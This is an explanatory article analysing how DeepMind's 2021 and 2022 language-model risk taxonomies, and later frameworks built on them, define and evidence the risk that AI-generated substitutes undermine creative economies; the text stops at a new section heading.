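# Harm to creative economies in DeepMind's language model risk taxonomies (Weidinger et al., 2021 and 2022)

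## What are the two papers, and where do they place harm to creative work?

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict text and can then generate it. In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and 22 co-authors at DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a report that sorts 21 possible harms into six areas. One of the 21 is undermining creative economies. Language models could produce cheap substitutes for the work of writers and other artists without infringing their copyright, and so reduce what that work earns. In June 2022, Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues published a shorter, sixteen-page version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

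Both papers are risk taxonomies, which organize possible harms by kind or cause but don't measure them. Their authors choose which harms to name, which to group together and how much space to give each, and anyone who builds on the list inherits those choices. Both papers place harm to creative economies in the last of six risk areas, alongside carbon emissions.

### Who wrote them, when and how

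Both papers list the same 23 authors, in a slightly different order. All of them worked at DeepMind, which was building its own language models at the time. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced the release of the 2021 paper on 8 December 2021, alongside two technical papers. One described Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that beat earlier models on a number of tests. The other described RETRO, a design that looks up relevant passages while it predicts and takes less energy to train.

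The taxonomy is a developer's own account of what could go wrong with its technology. Weidinger and colleagues think developers should do this work. They point out that few groups had access to raw models and that the groups that trained the models often also built the applications, so much of the duty to find and fix problems fell on those groups. They intend the taxonomy to map out challenges for researchers, make the risks easier for the public to discuss, and help organisations that work on language models make responsible decisions.

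Weidinger and colleagues first held horizon-scanning workshops (structured attempts to spot problems before they occur) with DeepMind researchers from several disciplines. They then reviewed the literature to deepen the analysis and check for gaps, covering sociotechnical research, gender studies, philosophy and political science, technical work on safety and benchmarks, policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. They don't list economics or copyright law by name, although the creative risk depends on both. (The entry on jobs does cite labour economists.) They also don't describe consulting writers, musicians or publishers. They say the taxonomy needs more perspectives and suggest interviews and case studies as possible next steps.

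This hardly matters for some of the 21 risks. A researcher can query a model to find out whether it leaks phone numbers. But laboratory tests can't show whether machine-made imitations would hurt a novelist's sales, because that depends on readers and publishers.

Both papers discussed language models competing with human authors before most readers had ever used such a model. OpenAI had announced the first version of its image generator DALL-E in January 2021, eleven months before the report came out. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which helped make machine-made pictures popular, only reached the public in July and August 2022, a few weeks after the FAccT conference. The chatbot ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. According to the HISTORY.com editors (2025), in *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users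 by January 2023, and by June 2026 it had more than a billion.

### Six areas and two labels

The six risk areas in the 2021 report are discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, where a model reveals private or dangerous facts; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms, where people trust a chatbot too much or confide in it; and "Automation, access, and environmental harms". The last area includes the risk to creative economies.

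Weidinger and colleagues also label each risk as observed or anticipated. In the 2022 paper, an observed risk is one for which they already had evidence in language models, and an anticipated risk is one that nobody had yet seen but that they thought likely enough to merit attention. The 2021 report described an observed risk as a well-documented problem in need of mitigation, and an anticipated one as needing further analysis to establish how likely it was and when it would be a serious concern. The 2022 definition of an anticipated risk is slightly stronger, since it implies that somebody had judged each one to be reasonably likely.

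Both papers label the creative risk "anticipated". Roughly half of the entries in the 2022 paper have the same label, so it doesn't indicate special doubt about this risk. The label did affect the level of detail, though. The 2022 paper gives observed risks separate passages on evidence and mitigation but outlines anticipated ones more coarsely, with a single paragraph for the creative risk.

An appendix to the 2021 report lists the evidence behind each risk. For creative economies, the only item is Kane Hsieh's 2019 collection of machine-written poems. The collection is decent evidence that a model can imitate a poet, but not that any poet has lost a sale. The capability existed in 2021 but the economic harm was a forecast, so "anticipated" was the right label.

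### The company it keeps

The sixth area of the 2021 report holds four risks, and the other three differ a good deal from the creative one.

Environmental harm is the most concrete. Running large models takes energy, and cooling the data centres takes fresh water. In both papers, Weidinger and colleagues label this risk as observed, and they had measurements to cite. They report that training Gopher emitted about as much carbon dioxide as 300 passenger round trips between London and New York.

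The second entry covers inequality and job quality. The authors expected language models to automate some paid tasks, such as answering customer-service queries, translating documents and writing code, but judged the risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term to be relatively low. They worried more that the models would create few well-paid jobs in research and development and many badly paid, faster-paced jobs with less autonomy, such as checking a model's output for errors.

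Unequal access means that people without a fast connection, suitable hardware, the right skills or a language that the model handles well would benefit less from it, which could widen the gap between rich and poor. Weidinger et al. concede that almost any breakthrough technology spreads its benefits unevenly.

The creative entry concerns works that lose buyers. A reader could most easily confuse it with the jobs entry, which concerns workers who lose tasks or good conditions. A customer-service agent whose employer installs a chatbot belongs under jobs. A poet whose readers are happy with generated poems in the same style belongs under creative economies. The poet may never have had a job to lose, so employment statistics could easily miss this harm, though they would register what happened to the agent.

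The two harms can overlap. The authors count news articles among the works at risk, so a staff reporter could be harmed both as an employee whose tasks are automated and as a writer whose articles readers no longer pay for. But a model could cause either harm without the other.

### A summary that doesn't fit

A table near the start of the 2021 report summarizes each area by its mechanism, its types of harm and the risks it contains. The mechanism listed for the sixth area is that language models underpin widely used applications that benefit some groups disproportionately. This describes unequal access exactly and covers most of the entry on jobs and inequality.

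Unequal access to the technology is a poor description of the creative risk. A novelist who loses readers to cheap imitations is harmed by competition, and wider access would increase that competition. If everyone could generate a passable imitation for free, the novelist would probably be worse off. One could stretch the mechanism to fit by saying that readers and technology companies gain while authors lose, but this would be true of nearly any new competitor in any market. It also leaves out the distinctive feature of this case, that the competing product borrows from the work it displaces.

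The list of harms in the same table fits no better, because it leaves out creative work. It includes growing social inequality, the loss of high-quality and safe employment, and environmental harm. "Undermining creative economies" appears in the table only as the title of a risk, with no description of the damage.

In the 2021 report, short sample exchanges between a user and a model illustrate the risks in the first five areas. In one, for instance, a question draws out a bigoted answer. The sixth area has no such examples because, according to a footnote, its risks are hard to express in that format. This is clearly true of the risk to creative work. A single generated poem may be harmless, but a great many of them could hurt poets through their effect on the market, which nobody can see by reading one poem.

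Weidinger et al. also trace risks to their origins, such as the choice of training data, the way a model learns, the cost of computing or how people use the model. They do not explicitly assign the creative risk to any of these. The closest fit is deliberate use, where they note that some tools, such as certain kinds of surveillance, may do harm precisely when they are accurate. A model that imitates an author well enough to replace the author's books would be another example. The creative risk therefore differs from toxic language or false medical advice, where the harm comes from a model's faults and better engineering might reduce it.

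Weidinger et al. (2021) call many of the risks in this area more abstract or indirect than those in the other five, but add that this does not make them less pressing. They say the outcome will depend on commercial, economic and social factors, so the contribution of language models is uncertain and hard to forecast. The 2022 paper repeats this caution and describes the evidence for the area as mixed. The caution seems justified for creative work. A writer's income can fall because of a recession, a change in a retailer's terms or a shift in taste, and separating out the effect of language models would take data that did not exist in 2021.

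### What moved in 2022

"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models", the 2022 FAccT version, renames the area "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". The new name suits the creative risk better, because a loss of income from creative work is a socioeconomic harm but not obviously a matter of automation or access. The paper also improves the summary table. The mechanism now refers to applications that "benefit and harm different groups", which allows for people who lose out, and the types of harm now include "Undermining creative industries". However, the evidence listed for this area covers environmental damage and unequal benefits, but not creative industries.

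"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) classes unequal access as an observed risk and a well-documented problem. "Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" (2022) classes it as anticipated, which leaves environmental cost as the only observed risk of the four in this area. The 2022 paper doesn't explain the change. A plausible reason is its stricter definition of an observed risk, since there was ample evidence that people have unequal access to technology in general, but much less that language models had made things worse. However, the 2022 table still cites evidence that the benefits of large language models are unequally distributed, so the text and the table don't quite agree. It would be unwise to read much into small differences of status within this area.

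The 2022 paper still lists harm to creative economies as an anticipated risk and leaves its substance roughly unchanged. Weidinger and a later set of co-authors redefined the category in 2023.

### What the papers leave out

Both papers cover only harms from operating language models, which leaves out some of the harms that artists would soon complain about. Weidinger and colleagues explicitly exclude anything that happens earlier, and refer readers elsewhere for the working conditions of people who label data, the hardware supply chain and the environmental impact of training. They don't mention writers whose books and articles end up in the training data, but the same rule excludes them. If a company copies a novel to train a model, the novelist's complaint is about training, whether or not the model ever writes anything resembling the novel. A model that reproduces passages of the novel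 word for word is in scope, because that happens in operation, and Weidinger and colleagues treat it as a separate concern from substitution.

The papers also leave out risks that depend on a specific application, except for general-purpose chatbots. This exclusion is in tension with the sixth area, where the stated source of harm is widely used applications. Harm to creative work would also depend heavily on the product. A tool that helps a poet find a rhyme and a service that fills an online bookshop with generated novels could run on the same model, but they would affect human writers very differently.

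The last exclusion has aged most visibly. Weidinger and colleagues do not discuss risks that depend on combining language with other media, such as images, though they remark that several of their insights would also apply there. The artists in the creative entry are therefore mostly writers, with some mention of music. The entry does not cover illustrators and photographers, whose work the image generators of summer 2022 could imitate from a typed description.

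## How do the authors think a language model could undermine creative work?

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) worry that a language model could undermine creative work by imitating it in ways the law allows.

### From one imitation to a smaller market

A person would need some talent and probably weeks of work to write a convincing new story in the style of the fantasy novelist Neil Gaiman, while a language model needs seconds. Weidinger and colleagues note that exploiting an artist's ideas in this way with human labour would take a lot of time or money.

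The output must then differ enough from the original not to infringe copyright, but be similar enough to serve as a "credible substitute", something that a buyer would accept in place of a particular human work. A near copy would be an excellent substitute but would probably infringe, while a vaguely similar story is legally safe but buyers may not want it. The argument only works where some output meets both conditions, and how often that happens must vary a lot between kinds of work. For example, someone who wants a thriller for a train journey may accept any of a hundred, but a couple who want a certain song at their wedding won't accept a different one.

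Weidinger and colleagues then suggest that automated production at scale could cannibalise the market for human-authored works and make creative or innovative work less profitable. They don't argue that people would write less as a result, although that is presumably why the harm should matter to people who aren't artists.

The argument also changes slightly when it turns to scale. Until then, it concerns model output that replaces a particular work. But the market for human writing could shrink even if no generated book resembled any human one, because readers have limited time and generated books would fill some of it. Weidinger and colleagues don't distinguish between these two possibilities. A developer could reduce the first by stopping its model from imitating named authors, but that would have little effect on the second, which requires only that generated books be good enough to read.

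### A loophole, or how copyright normally works?

Weidinger and colleagues think language models could conceivably create "a new loophole in copyright law". This is misleading, because copyright has never covered ideas. In the United States the rule is in section 102 of the copyright statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Subject matter of copyright*. The section protects original works of authorship, including literary and musical works, but "in no case" does the protection extend to "any idea", or to procedures, processes, systems or methods of operation. A plainer version appears in the Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States: "Only the expression of an idea or fact can be copyrighted."

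Any novelist may write about a school for wizards, because that is an idea, but the text of a particular novel about such a school is protected expression. An author's general style is usually unprotected, though the line between idea and expression isn't sharp. A story that borrowed a novelist's distinctive characters might infringe copyright even if every sentence in it were new.

A model that writes a new ghost story in Gaiman's manner isn't exploiting a legal loophole. Human writers have always been free to imitate each other's manner, and whole genres exist because they did.

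This objection has a good reply. Writers could live with the freedom to imitate partly because few people could use it well. A decent pastiche took skill and time, so imitations were scarce and the original writer had a head start. A model can remove most of that practical protection without any change to the statute. This version of the argument survives the objection, and the remark about human labour in Weidinger et al.'s first sentence already contains it. But the problem is then that a rule made when imitation was difficult may work badly when imitation is easy, rather than that models evade copyright law.

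Weidinger and colleagues think the risk may be strongest for creative works, including literature, news articles and music, and may extend to scientific works. Copyright law leaves news and science even more exposed than fiction. The Supreme Court wrote in 1985, in a line that accompanies the Ninth Circuit instruction, that "No author may copyright his ideas or the facts he narrates", and the statute also excludes discoveries. Most people read a news report for its facts, so a model could lawfully restate much of what they came for, which it couldn't do with a poem. News is therefore arguably a better example than the poetry that Weidinger and colleagues chose. Science is a worse example, at least of a threat to authors' income, because researchers rarely earn anything from sales of their papers. A substitute would hurt journal publishers and textbook writers first.

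### The comparison with patents

Weidinger and colleagues compare the risk to "patent-busting", which they define in a footnote as making something similar enough to an invention to capture its market, but distinct enough not to violate the patent. Their example is a drug that resembles a patented one and has the same pharmacological effect. If the new drug is more widely accessible than the original, patients gain, although the original manufacturer loses.

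They call the equivalent move against copyrighted works "copyright-busting", and think it too might bring significant social benefits by giving more people access to educational or creative material. They don't weigh these benefits against the harm to artists, and write only that the distribution of benefit and harm merits further consideration.

They cite Rimmer's *Patent-busting* (2013) for the term "patent-busting", but Rimmer uses the word differently. The chapter evaluates the Public Patent Foundation, an American organisation that challenges the validity of high-profile patents, and discusses the dispute over Myriad Genetics' patents relating to breast and ovarian cancer. If a court strikes down a patent, anyone may make the invention itself, so nobody needs a near copy. Patent lawyers usually call the practice described in the footnote "designing around" a patent.

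This affects the claim about public benefit. When a patent challenge succeeds, the court has found that the owner wasn't entitled to the monopoly, so the result is fairly easy to welcome. The novelists in the copyright case have valid copyrights, so any benefit from imitating them has to come from cheaper or more plentiful reading. Weidinger et al. would need separate evidence for that.

The drug example is useful, but it fits creative work imperfectly. Imitations of creative work are less likely to satisfy the buyer, because readers often want a book by a particular person, whereas two compounds that lower blood pressure equally well are more or less interchangeable to patients. But creative work is also far cheaper to imitate. A rival drug company has to find a compound that the patent doesn't cover and then pay for trials, while someone who imitates a style has no patent to avoid and little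 to pay for.

### Stories in the style of Gaiman, poems in the style of Frost

The authors give three examples of imitation. The first is a set of short stories in the styles of Gaiman and the comic fantasy writer Terry Pratchett. Both papers attribute these to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The stories actually come from a July 2020 Reddit thread, where a user called summerstay had posted work by GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. (The thread title in the 2021 bibliography does mention GPT-3.) The error credits the older model with an ability it seems to have lacked. Summerstay remarked that GPT-2 could start a story but had great difficulty ending one, while GPT-3 seemed able to end very short ones.

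One reader in the thread thought that a few touch-ups would make both stories pass as real, and another would have believed that Gaiman wrote the first. But several felt that the Pratchett piece had the rhythm of his prologues and none of the humour, and one found the Gaiman story incoherent. In it, an angel complains that its food is the wrong colour, flies to hell and eats the universe.

A line in that story shows how close a lawful imitation can come. The devil tells the angel, "I understand everyone." One reader liked the line enough to search for it online and found no earlier source. Another replied with an exchange from Gaiman's comic *Death: The Time of Your Life*, in which a character tells Death, "you love everyone". The resemblance may be a coincidence. Either way, the line sounds like Gaiman but is too different from his to be a copy, which is the combination Weidinger and colleagues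 had in mind.

The thread also suggests that a convincing imitation still took some human work in 2020. One commenter wondered how many retries and adjusted prompts it took to get a decent story. Another thought a later sample, a humour column in the style of Dave Barry, was nearly good enough to publish if a good editor fixed the parts that didn't fit.

The second example is *transformer poetry* (Hsieh, 2019), a book for which Hsieh gave GPT-2 the opening lines of 26 well-known poems and printed what it wrote next, mostly unedited. The page for Robert Frost begins with five lines from "The Road Not Taken", and the page for Maya Angelou with a stanza from "Still I Rise", so the passages that sound most like the poets are the ones they wrote. The continuations vary a good deal. Frost's stays on topic, with the traveller looking for a way onto "The lonely highway of my life". The continuation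 of Walt Whitman's elegy for Abraham Lincoln moves to R'lyeh, a sunken city from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The continuation of Dr. Seuss's *The Lorax* consists of the word "BANG!" four times.

Hsieh wrote that the book was not meant to have scientific or literary value, and urged readers who didn't know the poems to put it down and read the originals first. The joke depends on knowing the real poems, so the book is close to the opposite of a substitute for them.

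Verse by Verse, a Google tool, is the third example and the weakest, because it might help a working poet as easily as replace one. According to *Augmenting Poetry Composition with Verse by Verse* (2021), one model writes a large stock of lines in advance in the styles of classic American poets. A second model then picks lines from the stock that could follow the one the user has just written. The user composes the poem and the tool only makes suggestions, which its developers contrast with earlier systems that generated whole poems.

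The examples show that imitation was possible by 2020, though uneven, but they provide almost no evidence about sales. Of the four writers the authors name, only Gaiman was still alive, so any income lost on the other three's work would have been lost by their heirs and publishers. None of the sources describes anyone buying an imitation in place of the real thing. The closest is a commenter in the Reddit thread who would have looked for more work by the writer of the first story if the writer had been human. That suggests some interest in the story itself, but it was free to read, and much of its appeal was that a machine had written it.

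### When does an imitation cost an author money?

An example with invented numbers shows what evidence the argument needs. Suppose a novelist sells 10,000 copies a year and earns $2 on each, for an income of $20,000. Then imitations of her novels generated by a language model appear. In the table, "total copies" means her books and the imitations combined.

| Imitations' share of sales | Total copies sold | Copies she sells | Her income |
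|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 8,000 | $16,000 |
| 20% | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | 15,000 | 12,000 | $24,000 |
| 50% | 15,000 | 7,500 | $15,000 |

Suppose imitations take 20% of the market. If the market doesn't grow, she loses 20% of her income. If it grows by a quarter, she loses nothing. If it grows by half, perhaps because some people try a cheap imitation and then want the real thing, she earns more than before.

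More generally, if the imitations take a share *s* of sales and the total market grows by a proportion *g*, her new income is her old income multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*). Her income falls when that product is below 1. To prevent that, the market has to grow by 25% if the imitations take 20% of sales, double if they take half, and grow to ten times its size if they take 90%. Growth could plausibly make up for the loss of a modest share of sales, but hardly for the loss of most of them.

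The imitations have the same 20% share in three of these rows, but the result for her is different each time, so market share alone can't determine whether she is harmed. At a given price, the harm depends on how many of her own sales she loses, minus any she gains from new readers. In the second row, every imitation sold replaces one of her books. In the third, the imitations sell more copies (2,500), but she loses nothing overall. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to know what the buyers would have done without the imitations. The researcher couldn't learn this by counting generated books or testing how well a model can mimic her prose.

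She could also lose money by having to lower her price. Suppose she keeps all 10,000 sales this way but earns only $1.50 a copy. Her income falls to $15,000, which is worse than losing a fifth of her readers at the old price. A credible substitute can therefore reduce her income even if few people buy it.

### What the 2022 version cut

In the 2022 paper, Weidinger and colleagues keep the entry's opening sentence word for word and cut or rearrange most of the rest.

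| Part of the entry | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Using artists' ideas at less than the cost of human labour | Present | Unchanged |
| Lower profits from creative or innovative work | "Deployed at scale, this may undermine" them | "This may undermine" them |
| New loophole in copyright law | "Conceivable" | Cut |
| Credible substitute for a particular work | Present | Present |
| Patent-busting | Comparison, definition and drug example | Comparison only |
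| Generated content cannibalising the market | Present | Cut |
| Kinds of work at risk | Literature, news, music, perhaps science | No list |
| Gaiman, Pratchett, Frost and Angelou imitations | Present | Present, as a sign that emulating styles is possible |
| Verbatim reproduction of training data | A distinct concern, legally unsettled | A distinct concern |
| Public benefit from wider access | Present | Cut |

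Some of these changes are improvements. With the word "loophole" removed, the entry no longer implies that copyright once covered ideas. The new remark that the examples suggest "emulation of artist's styles is possible" is about as strong as the evidence supports.

The cuts also weaken the argument. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues briefly explained how one substitute could become a problem for a whole market: substitutes could be produced automatically at scale and then cannibalise sales. In the shorter 2022 version, they go straight from a substitute for a particular work to lower profits for creative work in general. They also no longer mention wider access, so someone who read only the 2022 paper would not learn that they had seen it as a possible benefit. They don't explain the cuts, but the most likely reason is space.

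The taxonomies distinguish substitution from verbatim reproduction, and the two call for different remedies. A developer can compare a model's output with the training data and block long matching passages. That filter wouldn't prevent substitution, where the output doesn't match any passage in the data.

### What could anyone do about it?

Weidinger and colleagues write in 2021 that for each of their risks "there are feasible paths to mitigation", but they don't name one for this risk. They list general measures, such as public policy, product design and limits on a model's release, without applying any of them to creative work. For risks that arise from deliberate use, they suggest regulation and denying access to people who want to cause harm. That doesn't help much here, because a parent who asks for a bedtime story in Pratchett's style, for example, doesn't want to harm anyone.

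In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues propose measures for environmental and socioeconomic harms as a group: more efficient computing, sustainable energy, inclusive design of applications, economic and environmental policy, training in new skills, and monitoring of the models' socioeconomic effects. Several of these are clearly meant for other risks in the group. Training might help a translator find other work, but it wouldn't restore the income from a novel that readers have stopped buying. More efficient computing could even hurt authors by making imitations cheaper to generate. Weidinger and colleagues warn in general terms that reducing one risk can worsen another, but they don't mention this case.

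"Economic policy" could include something useful, such as payments to writers whose work a model draws on, but Weidinger et al. don't specify any such scheme. Monitoring is the most relevant item on the list. It wouldn't protect anyone's income alone, but if it tracked writers' sales and prices as well as the volume of generated text, it could begin to show how much income they were losing to imitations.

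## How did later taxonomies change the category?

In October 2023, a Google DeepMind group that included several of the same researchers redefined the creative risk. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) describes it as "Substituting original works with synthetic ones, hindering human innovation and creativity". The paper covers systems that generate images, audio and video as well as text, so illustrators and musicians now clearly belong in the category.

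The new definition drops the copyright argument and the comparison with patents. It also defines the harm as a loss of creativity rather than of profit, but the authors don't explain how substitution would cause that loss. One plausible route is lost income, since a novelist who can't live on her books may take another job and write fewer of them. Another is discouragement, since a teenager who sees a model write better sonnets than hers may stop practising, even if she never expected to be paid. A fund for working writers might help the novelist but wouldn't help the teenager.

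Their example of the harm is that generated works could make aesthetic styles more alike. This poorly matches the category's title, "Undermine creative economies". If a thousand designers ask the same image generator for a poster, the posters may look similar, but every designer could still have a job. Cheap imitations in a thousand different styles could ruin the artists who invented those styles without making the styles more alike.

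### One illustrator, three categories

An illustrator in 2023 might have complained that a company had trained an image generator on her pictures without asking, that her fees had fallen, and that clients were using generated pictures instead of hers. Weidinger and colleagues put each of these complaints in a different category.

The new category, "Misappropriation and exploitation", belongs to the area of harms to human autonomy and integrity. Its example is training on an artist's work without consent, which the 2021 and 2022 papers had excluded altogether. The placement is sensible because the company has ignored the artist's wishes even if she never loses a commission. The category also covers reproducing content without consent or fair compensation, so it can include verbatim copying.

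"Inequality and precarity" uses lower pay and precarious conditions for creative professionals, such as illustrators and sound designers, as its example. Only the replacement of original works remains under "Undermine creative economies".

The 2023 paper marks its examples of training and pay as real-world, and its example of increasingly similar styles as hypothetical. These marks apply only to the particular examples cited, so they don't show that substitution was still speculative in 2023. Another example might have been marked differently. The 2023 scheme also moves the most likely evidence of substitution out of the creative category. If a magazine replaces an illustrator with an image generator and fees fall as a result, the fall in fees is economic damage from substitution. The 2021 definition would have counted it as evidence for the creative risk, but the 2023 scheme counts it as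 precarity. The creative category keeps mostly the cultural effects, which are harder to document.

Still, the separation is useful for choosing a remedy. A company could settle the complaint about consent by licensing every picture in its training data, but the generator it sells could replace the people who drew those pictures.

### Why prompts can't measure it

Weidinger and colleagues also collected all the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. They found 83 for representation harms, such as stereotyping, but few or none for several other risks, especially information and safety harms, harms to autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. All three of the illustrator's complaints fall into these poorly covered areas. The survey may have missed some work by economists that this group didn't know of. The shortage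 of evaluations is also not evidence that the harm is large or small, because it shows only that nobody had a good way to check.

Most existing evaluations examined what a model can produce. The authors call this the capability layer and argue for two more: human interaction, which concerns the people who use or encounter a system, and systemic impact, or its effects on society, the economy and the environment. For the creative risk, a capability evaluation might test whether a model can write a convincing story in Neil Gaiman's style. A human interaction evaluation might offer readers that story alongside one by Gaiman and record which they buy. A systemic impact evaluation would measure whether writers' sales and incomes fall.

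They name the creative economy as a possible subject for systemic evaluation but don't work through an example. In their discussion of misinformation, they argue that societal harms can only be measured empirically once a system is in use, because the effects need time and wide adoption. The same must be true of artists' incomes, since testing a model with prompts wouldn't show whether publishers had started paying smaller advances.

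The paper describes several methods for this layer, and each would have trouble with creative work:

- **Pilot studies.** A magazine could use generated illustrations for a year and record how much less it spent on artists. But if every magazine did this, the displaced artists would compete for the remaining work and push fees down everywhere. The authors warn that small experiments can mislead when wide adoption changes the result.
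- **Forecasts.** Researchers can list the tasks in an illustrator's job and estimate how many a model could do. This gives a measure of exposure, but an exposed illustrator might produce twice as many pictures or lose her job.
- **Studies after release.** These can use real sales and wages. However, it's hard to isolate the effect of AI from everything else that happened, and the results come too late to influence how the developer built the system.

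Comparing places with different levels of access to an AI system can help isolate its effects. The paper cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that made this comparison for activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. A similar comparison might work for books, though a generated novel can reach readers in a country where the model is unavailable.

It is also unclear who would carry out the evaluations. The paper gives AI developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and describes governments and other outside groups as often best placed to study systemic effects. It also assigns everyone involved some responsibility at every layer. This division is reasonable because governments hold tax and employment records, but for creative work it leaves the most important measurement to someone other than the company that released the model.

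### From creative economies to human effort

The 2022 paper also became the starting point for a much larger project, led from the research group MIT FutureTech. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal *Patterns*, compiles 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks.

To sort the risks by type of harm, they started with the 2022 paper's six areas, because that paper and its two companions were among the most cited in their review and its categories were among the most comprehensive. They then coded risks from the other frameworks against these areas, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated the process. They ended with seven domains and 24 subdomains.

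The creative risk kept its number, 6.3, but its name changed twice. It began as "Undermining creative economies". After the first 100 risks it became "Undermining economic and cultural value of human effort", and after another 100 "Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort". Slattery and colleagues don't explain why they renamed this entry. In general, they amended entries when a risk fitted a broad area but none of its existing entries. In the second round, they wanted labels that also worked for AI systems other than language models.

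| Source | Name | What the definition covers | Parent category | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 report | Undermining creative economies | Cheap substitutes that avoid infringing copyright and make creative work less profitable | Automation, access, and environmental harms | Anticipated |
| 2022 paper | Undermining creative economies | Substitutes for particular works that make creative work less profitable | Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Anticipated |
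| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Undermine creative economies | Synthetic works that replace originals and hinder creativity | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Hypothetical example |
| Slattery and colleagues, 2026 | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | AI that creates economic or cultural value and destabilizes systems that rely on human effort | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | None assigned |

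The final version is much broader, covering coding and invention as well as art, music and writing. The possible damage includes less appreciation of human skill, disruption of knowledge-based industries and a more uniform culture.

Computer code does not fit this category well. Slattery et al. suggest that developers who request ready-made code from an AI may be a particularly damaging case. But most programmers earn a salary, so the obvious harm to them is a lost or worse job, which belongs in subdomain 6.2, on inequality and the quality of employment. The description of 6.2 lists software engineering among the industries that AI could take over. The 2021 report separated job losses from falling demand for creative works, and the broader category blurs that distinction.

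The repository's longer description of 6.3 also brings back copyright. It begins with companies that train models on protected works without permission and users who extract those works word for word. It then covers models that borrow an author's style without unlawful copying, and the income that authors could lose. So the repository reunites most of what the 2023 paper had separated. It also adds a harm that doesn't depend on sales. A model might use Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander art in its designs without acknowledging or respecting the art's symbolic meaning.

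### How many frameworks share the worry?

According to Slattery and colleagues, 23 of the 72 frameworks with risks they could code (32%) include something that belongs in 6.3, while 63% cover unfair discrimination and 38% cover environmental harm. Only 2% of the individual risks belong in 6.3, so a framework that mentions the subject typically gives it about one entry.

The 32% probably overstates how many frameworks make the argument about lawful substitutes. Three of the 23 are the DeepMind papers from 2021, 2022 and 2023, but others may be counted because they mention copying. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Generative AI Profile of 2024 treats intellectual property as a separate risk, a category that suits verbatim copying much better than lawful pastiche. Slattery et al. count the profile under 6.3 but under neither of the subdomains for jobs and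 the distribution of benefits.

Solaiman and colleagues' 2023 framework for evaluating the social impact of generative AI groups creative work with jobs and the distribution of benefits. This is closer to the 2021 report, where the creative risk was one of several economic harms.

In the repository's description of 6.3, Slattery et al. cite five works for the point that a model can benefit from an author's style without unlawful copying. Three are the DeepMind papers, and another is a 2024 report on AI assistants led by Iason Gabriel, who also co-wrote the 2023 evaluation paper. Only the fifth, a survey by Cui and colleagues, comes from a different group. These citations may be examples rather than a full list, but they suggest that few people made the original argument, which is a reason not to treat the 23 frameworks as 23 independent judgements. The count also omits the report on AI assistants.

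The frameworks also disagree about who causes the harm. Slattery et al. coded 48% of the risks in 6.3 as the result of human decisions and 35% as the result of an AI system's actions, with the rest mixed or unclear. For fraud and scams, they attributed 81% of the risks to humans. The disagreement is understandable, because when a generated novel displaces one written by a person, the developer, the person who prompted the model, the shop that stocked the book and the reader who bought it all played a part.

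Some safety tests leave the subject out. Neither SafetyBench, a 2023 multiple-choice test for language models, nor a 2023 safety assessment of Chinese language models has an entry in the repository's socioeconomic and environmental domain. The reason is probably the same one that kept sample dialogues out of the 2021 report's sixth area. A test can elicit a slur or a dangerous recipe from a model, but it can't detect a fall in royalties from the model's answers.

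### What shows up in incident reports

Another way to revise a taxonomy is to compare it with real incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took 499 incidents from two public databases and coded who was harmed, how, and what had gone wrong. Their initial list of harms combined the 2023 DeepMind taxonomy with one by Abercrombie and colleagues. They recorded at most two harms per incident. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst case.

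They did find substitution. Some of the incidents they coded as societal and cultural harms were controversies over the use of AI output in place of a human artist's work. They attribute these to "undisclosed or unwelcome use", meaning use that defies an expectation of human expertise, labour or creativity. So by 2025 the replacement of artists had been reported as well as forecast.

These controversies show that people objected, but they are weak evidence of whether artists earned less. If a publisher openly switches to generated covers and nobody complains, the illustrators lose just as much work, but there may be no incident to report.

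Both databases define an incident as a single event, but Li and colleagues note that the devaluation of human creativity may take months or years to measure. They also decline to treat a copyright violation today as a sign that artists will be worth less later. A novelist whose sales fall by 3% a year for ten years would never appear in either database, so a low count of such cases would not show that the harm is rare.

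Most of the incidents harmed people who had not chosen to use the AI system involved. The creative risk fits this pattern, since a writer can lose readers to generated books without ever using a chatbot.

Li et al. added one harm that they hadn't found in earlier taxonomies. They call it "Overburdening ecosystems" and define it as using generative AI in a way that pollutes a space meant for human productivity or creativity. In their example, editors at several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission portals.

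This route to harm differs from the one in the 2021 report, where a model's output had to be a credible substitute for human work. The magazines' editors didn't think the generated stories were good, but human writers still lost a place to send their own stories. That loss didn't depend on readers buying generated stories.

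## Has the harm they anticipated been observed?

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues had a little evidence that a language model could write a credible substitute for human work, and almost none that such substitutes would reduce human creators' sales or income. By the end of 2026, researchers had tested both claims, and the results varied widely by kind of work. American judges had also begun to disagree about how copyright law applies.

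### Can a model write a credible substitute?

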